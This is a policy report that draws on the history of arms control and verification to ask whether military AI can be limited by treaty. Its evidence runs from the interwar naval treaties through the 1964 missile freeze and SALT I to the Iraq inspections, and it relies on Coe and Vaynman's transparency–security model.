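# Lessons of past arms control for military AI: how agreements were negotiated and verified, and whether the same conditions hold

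## What is arms control, and how is compliance checked?

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or how they are used. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War, but states have also agreed limits on warships, poison gas, landmines, missile defences and military bases in Antarctica. Some of these agreements let rivals inspect each other's bases, but many included no checks on compliance. Governments are now discussing limits on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and the record of earlier agreements is the main evidence about whether such limits could work. This report examines what made those agreements possible and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

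According to a common account, verification becomes possible only once a technology has stopped changing fast, when negotiators have something settled to define and count. This seems to fit a government paper released in 2025 by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. The paper dates the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1974 to nearly a decade after the two sides had developed the weapons in question. But it also traces the negotiations back to the early 1960s, so the delay could just as well reflect slow diplomacy.

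According to the balance claim, rivals accept limits only once they are roughly equal in strength, or equally vulnerable. Wolfsthal (2020) makes the nuclear version of this claim in *Why Arms Control?*, arguing that the US–Soviet agreements lasted because each side was confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither had a reason to strike first. People who accept the common account usually allow for a few exceptions, which they credit to determined leaders.

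### What counts as arms control

The standard definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a guide for the US Congress, still uses it, defining arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces, Schelling and Halperin argued that even hostile states have reason to cooperate, because they share an interest in avoiding a war neither side wants and in holding down the costs and risks of an arms race.

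Arms control is defined by its purpose, so an agreement can qualify without reducing arsenals. Disarmament is narrower and means the complete elimination of some military capability.

Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that limits can apply at different stages of a weapon's life. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies to development. It aims to stop more states from acquiring the technology behind the bomb, while letting them run civilian nuclear plants under inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited possession by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 restricts deployment by banning nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, but it doesn't limit the size of arsenals. The Geneva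 Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their manufacture. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it, so in practice it was closer to a promise not to use these weapons first.

How easily compliance can be checked depends on which stage an agreement restricts and how strict the limit is. A gas attack is hard to hide, but by then the harm has happened, while a laboratory programme may stay secret for years. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a ceiling, because under a ban a single missile proves a violation. This was one reason the INF negotiators banned the whole class of missiles instead of allowing each side a few.

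### The ladder of checking

Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. Gathering it, or monitoring, is largely technical, more so than judging it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the steps for the US–Russian nuclear treaties. The treaty text defines what the parties may do. Satellites and inspectors collect data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. Some ambiguity always remains, so political leaders must decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation and how to respond. They can complain, wait for an explanation, build up their own forces or leave the treaty.

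Agreements differ greatly in how much compliance checking they provide for. Their provisions can be arranged in levels, from least to most checking, although many treaties combine several levels.

The lowest level of compliance checking is no oversight. The Geneva Protocol had no checking mechanism for 55 years, until the UN General Assembly began to create one in 1980. The next level is consultation, where a party can raise a suspicion and expect a discussion, but nobody has to allow an inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is roughly at this level. Its members can also exchange information voluntarily, but an attempt to add a verification protocol failed in 2001.

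Self-reporting requires states to report on their own conduct. Members of the Landmine Convention, for example, send the UN Secretary-General annual reports on their compliance. The treaty does not require routine inspections, and Landmine Monitor, a consortium of non-governmental organisations, does much of the outside checking.

National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, radar and seismometers, which it uses without the other side's help. It would run most of them anyway to watch its rivals. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), two agreements of 1972 relied on these tools alone to check compliance, with a commission for discussing doubts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped missile defences, and SALT I stopped the construction of new launchers for long-range land-based missiles.

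The United States and the Soviet Union chose what to limit partly according to what they could observe by satellite. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper from the 1980s, explains that the SALT agreements counted launchers because counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. But Wolfsthal notes that SALT I's launcher limits did little to restrain the number of warheads once a single missile could carry several.

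Cooperative monitoring needs the inspected state's consent. It includes exchanges of data, advance notice of military movements, seals and cameras in nuclear plants, and inspectors on site. It can also make a state's own satellites more useful. Under the START I treaty of 1991, for example, each side had to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other could count the missiles from orbit. Governments grant such access sparingly, in large part because it may reveal secrets that an enemy can exploit.

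### How much checking is enough

No verification system catches every violation. The UNIDIR handbook argues that a system only needs a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Arms controllers call verification that meets this standard "adequate".

A state that breaks an arms control agreement may gain a significant military advantage before the other side can respond. This is called breakout. Suppose a state would need two years to build enough hidden missiles to gain such an advantage, and its rival would need one year to respond. Monitoring is adequate if it detects the programme within the first year. If the first state could finish in six months, even instant detection would come too late, unless the rival had prepared its response in advance.

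How large a violation must be to matter depends on the size of the forces involved. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads. Ten hidden missiles would change little between arsenals of that size, but a great deal between two states with twenty missiles each. The threshold also depends on what a government thinks its weapons are for. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass tied the American standard of "adequate" verification in the 1960s and 1970s to a belief that small changes in already huge arsenals made no difference. The Reagan administration replaced it with a stricter demand for "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection. Krass linked that demand to a doctrine under which even a marginal lead was valuable. He concluded that disputes about verification were often disputes about strategy, or about whether to have arms control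 at all.

The terms "adequate" and "effective" verification have since become muddled. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service described a treaty as effectively verifiable if the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This is the standard previously called "adequate", which Krass thought was the only one that could keep a verification system workable.

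### How rare agreements are, and how states check them

In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on why rivals sign arms control agreements, Vaynman counts about 225 of them since 1713. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a smaller collection from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. During a two-day research sprint in April 2026, they sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the strongest form of oversight in each: none, consultation, self-reporting, or verification by an independent body with rights of access. Nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two, the US–Russian New START treaty,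 expired in February 2026.

The broad pattern is probably right, but the categories are rough. They leave out national technical means, so some agreements in the lower groups may have been checked extensively by satellite. Wan, Tefera and colleagues also list the SALT talks among the achievements of the inspection era, though Mayhew and colleagues make clear that SALT I had no inspectors. The INF and START inspections were "independent" only in a loose sense, since the two rivals inspected each other. The zero for the 2000s refers only to new agreements. Inspections continued under START I, which remained in force until December 2009.

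The two totals differ mainly because they cover different agreements. Vaynman starts a century earlier and includes any written agreement that restrains military power, even one that a victor imposes on a loser. Her list includes the Treaty of Versailles, demilitarised zones and treaties that end wars. The Uppsala database also includes agreements that are not ratified treaties, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) points out that negotiators framed the deal as a political agreement so that they could avoid a vote in the US Senate.

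Neither count shows how often attempts at arms control succeed, because neither is a list of attempts. The dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* comes closer, since it covers agreements that states proposed after 1945 as well as those they concluded. Unwritten restraint is also missing from the counts. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying during the Cold War without a formal agreement.

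Counting agreements also gives the Seabed Treaty the same weight as START I. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by scoring 31 agreements from the Uppsala database on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines factors such as the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 and the Seabed Treaty 13.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the connection is loose, as the low score for biological weapons shows.

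The researchers' explanation is political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentive and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other. The scores are weak evidence for this explanation, which is related to the balance claim. The three highest-scoring treaties are all bilateral nuclear treaties between the same two rivals, so they have much more in common than symmetry. The ranking also depends on weights the researchers chose themselves.

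Light oversight may be a sign of trust rather than of a weak agreement. Vaynman argues that states which already expect each other to comply have little reason to set up monitoring, while states that expect cheating usually sign nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' finding that agreements with more verification mechanisms had no larger share of signatories failing to ratify is also hard to interpret. Strict checks do not seem to stop signatories from ratifying, but governments unwilling to accept inspections may never have signed.

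### What "military AI" covers

"Military AI" covers several things that would need quite different agreements. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses. Banning all AI from war would be like nineteenth-century states agreeing to fight without industry. Those states did try to regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and the realistic candidates for arms control today are likewise particular uses of AI.

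An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example would be a small armed drone that searches for people and attacks them on its own. An observer might be unable to distinguish it from the same drone under remote control, which would not be an autonomous weapon system.

Targeting and decision-support software helps people choose what to attack, and the weapon they fire may be conventional. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is an example. When the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in the town of Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that identified the likely cause as old data in Maven, which still classified the site as a military compound. If that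 is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike, because people still made the decision to fire, however heavily they relied on the software.

AI in nuclear command and control means software in the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders or carry their orders. Few states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement on it would need few parties. But Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe whether a state was complying.

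General-purpose models, such as GPT-4 (Lamberth and Scharre's example in 2023) and its far more capable successors, are built for many tasks. The same model may help an army with logistics and software, or help an attacker with a cyber or biological weapon, so there may be no separate military version to count. Their physical footprint is largest during training, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Using a finished model takes far less computing power, and copies can spread quickly once it is released or stolen.

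## Why do rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons?

It is puzzling that rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons, because arming is so expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of global output. Suppose two rivals each spend an extra $10 billion a year on missiles and end up with the same relative strength as before. Both are poorer and no safer, so they would have done better to agree not to build the missiles. A deal could save money even if the race would have left one side ahead, because the weaker side could concede at the start what it would have to concede at the end, without either side paying for the weapons.

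Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons, because inspection could remove that fear. They accept that governments have it, since a state that keeps its promise while its rival secretly builds weapons may soon face a stronger enemy. But a government can prove that a factory makes no missiles by letting the other side look, which is easier than proving how determined it is to fight. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other. The question is then why governments refuse to let inspectors in.

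Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of these agreements to the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no way to be sure of Soviet compliance without them.

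### How the model works

Coe and Vaynman set out the argument in a model of two states, A and B, which are bargaining over disputed issues such as territory or influence. B can arm, and A tries to find out whether it is doing so. Each period runs in this order:

1. A either offers B a settlement for that period or takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the bargaining.
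2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring.
3. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. Each attempt has a cost and some chance of success.
5. If the attempt succeeds, both sides know at once. If it fails, B can try again later, and A may or may not detect the attempt before the next period.

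A learns of B's decision to arm only through a signal, which sometimes misses an attempt but never gives a false alarm. Both sides know everything else, including what each would gain or lose in a conflict.

B gains by arming against its rival, A, because a stronger B can demand better terms. Without a deal, B therefore keeps trying to arm, and A must either tolerate this or act first. B also stays closed to monitoring because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. B is not trying to hide its arming, since A already expects it.

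Under a deal between rivals A and B, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms than B could otherwise get. If A detects cheating, it withdraws those terms and the two return to arming or conflict. A monitors a "closed" deal with its own spies and national technical means, such as satellites, while in an "open" deal B also accepts cooperative monitoring.

### When outside monitoring is enough

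A closed deal works only if B expects cheating to cost at least as much as it brings in. Coe and Vaynman write the condition as:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- δ is the discount factor, meaning how much the next period counts compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that fails.
- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning the value that the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict.
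- k is the cost to B of one attempt.
- G is B's gain from being armed, compared with what it would get if A caught it and the deal collapsed.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain from one attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying, since A would rather have no deal than give away more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A can then see the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

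Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that δ is 0.95, S is 2, k is 0.1, λ is 0.1 and G is 10. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.85. The penalty is 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. For the penalty to at least equal the temptation, τ must be at least about 0.39.

| Illustrative case | λ | G | Detection needed (τ) | Chance that a persistent cheater arms before A catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
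| Starting case | 0.1 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Larger gain from arming | 0.1 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Faster arming | 0.2 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The detection rate A needs rises especially sharply when B can succeed faster. If B's chance of success in each period doubles, A has to detect almost every failed attempt to keep B's overall chance of succeeding undetected roughly the same. If G is 15 and λ is 0.2, the formula gives a required detection rate of about 1.56, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. B would be so likely to succeed within one period that even certain detection afterwards would come too late.

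Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring, because a secret bomb programme there is more likely to succeed quickly. They also conclude that warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look unlike anything civilian, so they can be monitored from outside. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, they argue, needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. This is compatible with the UNIDIR handbook's point that bans are easier to verify than ceilings, because violating a ban can be both easier to recognise and more valuable to the violator.

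The condition does not require the two states to be equally strong or the technology to have stopped changing. But rapid change can still prevent a deal if it lets B arm faster, gain more from arming or hide the work better.

### When inspectors make a deal harder

If A can't see enough from outside, B can raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. A would learn of any cheating quickly and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. The proof assumes that B can't do much arming before A can react, so it doesn't cover a weapon that B could finish almost instantly.

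Real inspections reveal more than that, and the extra information may help A in a war or an arms race. An open deal must therefore also meet a security requirement. Inspections must not give A so much useful information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

We can extend the illustrative numbers to show this. With δ at 0.95, the disputed issues are worth 20 in total over time. As in the starting case above, suppose conflict without inspections would be worth 13 to A and 5 to B, so it destroys 2, and B would get 15 once armed. B could always expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth about 5.9 to B, so A can get at most 14.1 from any deal that B would keep. If inspections showed A how to launch a strike worth 15 to A, A would prefer the strike to any terms B could accept. B would foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

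The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see and what else they would see at the same sites. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb takes less work, and a state could do it quickly at many military bases and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. Verifying a ban on bomb-making would therefore require inspectors in far more sensitive places. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets.

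The type of government also affects how much a country has to lose from inspection. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose than one where the army runs the factories and the state hides its economic and political troubles.

### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships without inspectors, but failed to agree on limits for their armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to test their theory.

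The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, reproduced in the Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for each of its five parties. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre, and with a few exceptions the parties could not start building any for ten years.

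The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the building pause to the end of 1936. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also required Britain to take five capital ships out of service, the United States three and Japan one, although each country could keep one of those ships for training.

Governments could check these limits from outside. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns. Spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large one. In the model's terms, arming was slow and detection was likely.

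Coe and Vaynman slightly overstate the case when they say the treaties had no cooperative monitoring. The Washington treaty required each power to tell the others promptly when it laid the keel of a new capital ship, and to give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The London treaty required similar reports on most smaller warships within a month. Voluntary reporting is a form of openness in their model, but these reports probably revealed little that would help an enemy, so they don't weaken the theory much.

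Another clause of the Washington treaty is harder to explain. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, again without providing for inspectors, although distant islands were presumably harder to watch than shipyards. Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans did not want Japanese inspectors to learn about the defences of the Philippines. That explains the lack of inspections, but not why the three powers thought they could do without them.

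Armies and air forces were much harder to monitor from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify which parts of the aircraft industry were civilian and which were military.

Inspectors could have told the difference. Allied officials supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, accepted that the supervision worked. But Germany had lost the war and had little choice about what it revealed, whereas Britain could refuse inspections. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also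 promised in the Locarno treaty to help protect France from a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French that the promise was worth very little. But France insisted on inspections, because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

The British documents are good evidence that the trade-off was real, but they don't fit the model exactly. In the model, the danger is that the monitoring state will attack or out-arm the state it inspects. British ministers also worried about losing the confidence of France, which they had promised to defend. A model with only two rivals leaves out that kind of harm. The documents show why Britain refused inspections, but not whether France and Germany would have reached an agreement if Britain had accepted them.

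Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts, or in internal British and American discussions, for the competing explanation that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive but never agreed on definitions, and each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

Coe and Vaynman explain Cold War arms control the same way. They argue that satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors, while the INF Treaty became possible only once inspections could be done without giving away as many secrets.

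### Iraq, where inspection threatened the regime

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 linked the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament and, as the Arms Control Association explains, put the burden of proof on Iraq. Inspectors came from UNSCOM, a new commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

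Outside monitoring could not have been enough, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War and still had the scientists to restart it. Thorough inspections could in principle have settled whether Iraq had nuclear weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group established that it had none, despite working during an insurgency.

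But Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear inspections that thorough. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and, according to Coe and Vaynman, reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to his Special Security Organization, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and American officials concluded that Iraq must be hiding weapons there.

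*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, argues instead that Iraq stopped cooperating because it came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever it did. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraqi leaders had some grounds for this belief. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

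The timing favours this second account for the early years. Iraq hid documents and blocked inspectors in 1991, well before UNSCOM began asking for more access to the palaces. It made its fullest disclosures in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected and Iraq assumed he had told the inspectors everything. The chapter accepts that the threat to the regime mattered later in the decade, especially after 1998, when overthrowing Saddam became official American policy. Neither account easily explains why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, although by then it faced the threat of invasion.

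The two accounts point to different remedies. If the main problem was what inspectors might reveal, negotiators needed a less intrusive way to verify compliance. If Iraq expected punishment whether or not it complied, negotiators needed a believable promise to lift the sanctions, and better inspection methods would have achieved little. Coe and Vaynman include a reward for compliance in their model, but they assume that A will reliably provide it as long as doing so is in A's interest. Domestic politics in Washington made that reliability doubtful.

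Iraq also shows that an explanation of why arms control is rare should include false alarms. The United States went to war in 2003 partly over weapons that Iraq had already destroyed. According to the CIA's own review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the agency's analysts failed to see events as a paranoid dictatorship would have. Iraq's record of concealment also made its later statements hard to believe, according to extracts from the review published by Time. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

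Using the UN as a go-between did not solve the problem either. In theory, a neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. This works only if both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies, and Iraq had reason to doubt at least that the UN would keep out spies.

### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off may not explain all of that spending, because it may have blocked some deals in a rivalry while other obstacles blocked the rest.

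The model also requires that both sides would gain from restraint. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) denies this for the United States and its main rivals, arguing that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order rather than stabilize it. Conflicting aims alone do not refute the model, because A and B want opposite things from the start and gain from an agreement only by avoiding the cost of arming. The objection is stronger if a government expects an arms race to exhaust its rival, or values the weapons for reasons that no settlement could satisfy. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) adds that states often use negotiations to seek a competitive advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on the other side accepting inferiority by treaty.

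Domestic politics barely appears in the model. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks at home can block agreements mainly because the trade-off prevents the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. The model assumes that both sides know what the other stands to gain from cheating, but in the book they are often unsure, and a new leader or public unrest can make them less sure. A state that was almost certain its rival would cheat may then think the chances are even and risk a deal with strict inspections, while a state that trusted its rival may start to worry and ask for a written agreement with light monitoring. Political change can also destroy agreements. The naval treaties restrained competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Japan and Germany brought the system down, even though battleships were still easy to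 count.

Agreement is also harder when more states can arm. Perkovich's *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* attributes the breakdown of nuclear arms control partly to competition among several powers and to domestic politics that punish compromise. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm. Even in this case, detection must be more reliable, because the surplus from a deal has to reward both states for complying. If each state has the values in the starting case above and the surplus is still 2, each must detect the other's failed attempts with a probability of about 0.88 instead of 0.39. The surplus would probably be larger in practice, since the deal would save the cost of two weapons programmes. With three or more rivals, each would also have to consider what an inspection revealed to the others, as Britain did when it worried about France.

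## Did verification have to wait until technology stopped changing?

The best evidence for the plateau claim comes from long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, which failed largely because it and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. By 1972 both countries had moved missiles from open launch pads into underground silos, and that year they limited their missile launchers in SALT I without any inspections. Negotiators seem to have succeeded once the technology was stable enough for them to count the launchers.

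### The 1964 freeze

In January 1964, President Johnson proposed to an eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels.

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, so the American plan covered civilian space rockets as well as missiles. The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how a technology's civilian uses affect attempts to limit it, describes the checks Washington wanted. Each side would declare the factories that made missiles or space rockets, say how many space rockets it planned to build and what they were for, and announce every launch so that inspectors could examine the rocket beforehand. The checks were meant to stop a government from stockpiling space rockets and converting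 them into missiles, without requiring either side to build fewer of them.

The Soviet Union refused the freeze. In March 1964 its ambassador in Washington described traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to a source note in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He was talking about closed nuclear plants, but the objection also applied to a freeze, which would have brought in inspectors without removing any missiles. A freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States.

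The State Department's *Summary of Actions*, a record of a mid-1964 meeting of senior American officials, lists four questions they had not settled: how to control launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, what counted as a missile defence system, and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance. The questions about research and missile defence would have been easier to answer if engineers had stopped producing new designs, which gives the plateau claim some support.

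Officials also worried about secrecy, because inspections of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal too much about American warheads. Coe and Vaynman cite a senior official who later said that mutual inspection of stocks was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Because the Soviets refused, Washington never had to decide whether it would accept its own plan.

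### How SALT I worked

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. The agreements were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and it also limited missile submarines.

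Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on three rules:

- Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means.
- Neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means.
- Neither side would use deliberate concealment to impede verification.

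The two prohibitions mattered because satellite monitoring is easy to obstruct. A government could have hidden its silo fields from its rival by building roofs over them. Under SALT I, that would have been a violation regardless of what the roofs covered. The rule against interference was vaguer. Vaynman and Volpe note that the agreements never defined "interference", although people often read the rule as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites. The rule did not stop either side from owning weapons that could attack them.

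The 1972 SALT I agreement also differed from the 1964 freeze proposal in that it limited the silos and submarines that launched missiles rather than the missiles themselves. Satellites could observe these launchers more reliably.

Even silos led to disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical review from 1978, begins its list of alleged Soviet violations with new "special-purpose" silos, which it also describes as launch control facilities. Finding a new silo did not establish whether it was a control facility or an extra launcher.

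### Better satellites or different missiles?

Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made a closed deal possible and let Washington drop its demand for inspections that Moscow would never accept.

The arrival of spy satellites can't be the whole explanation, because the United States already had them in 1964. (The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article misdates SALT I to 1979 instead of 1972, which makes the gap after 1964 fifteen years rather than eight.) In December 1962, the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint assessment of the Soviet space programme, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that they had already identified its major facilities.

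The analysts could not easily separate the space programme from the missile force. According to the 1962 estimate, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, the two programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". A modified R-7 intercontinental missile launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States used modified Atlas missiles to put its early Mercury space capsules into orbit. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this overlap was a major reason the freeze failed. Without inspections, neither side could be sure that the other's space rockets were not extra missiles.

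By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads, and they still stood on above-ground pads at well-known sites, where crews might prepare for days and then wait for good weather. Military missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so both countries put them in hardened silos in remote areas. In another National Intelligence Estimate, from 1971, American analysts wrote that more complicated Soviet space missions had required new boosters and launch facilities, separate from those of the missile force.

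Jane Vaynman co-wrote both explanations, and they are more compatible than they first appear. Silos were a useful sign only to someone who could see them, and Vaynman and Volpe accept in their appendix that the differences became easier to observe as satellites improved. But a sharper photograph of an R-7 on its launch pad in 1964 would not have shown whether it would carry a warhead or a satellite.

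The best evidence that the missiles themselves mattered comes from later treaties. The INF Treaty, START I and New START all included inspections of military sites, but none required access to the production or launch of civilian space rockets, which the United States had wanted in 1964. The two intelligence estimates are weaker evidence. They were studies of the Soviet space programme, not of how to verify a treaty, and the SALT talks were already under way by the time of the 1971 estimate. They show what American analysts believed, but not that this belief led the negotiators to give up on inspections.

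It is probably impossible to say how much each change contributed, because the satellites, the missiles and what the negotiators wanted to limit all changed within the same eight years. The relationship between the two sides' arsenals also changed. The relative weights matter less for the plateau claim, because neither explanation involves technology slowing down. Surveillance improved quickly, and missiles became recognisable because engineers kept developing them for a different job from space rockets.

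### Multiple warheads were still new

Missile technology was also still changing in 1972. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States was then concentrating on fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. SALT I did not restrict MIRVs, even though they were a major change in what a single missile could do.

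When the SALT II talks began in November 1972, one of the main American aims was to limit improvements in the quality of weapons as well as their numbers, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). Progress was slow, and an American paper attached to a draft treaty of November 1975, in the collection of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still lists verification of MIRVs as unresolved.

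A supporter of the plateau claim could reasonably reply that SALT I covered only silos and other launchers, and that silos had stopped changing even if warheads had not. But this defence makes the claim much weaker, because it means that rivals do not have to wait for a technology to stop changing if they can find and limit a part of it that stays recognisable.

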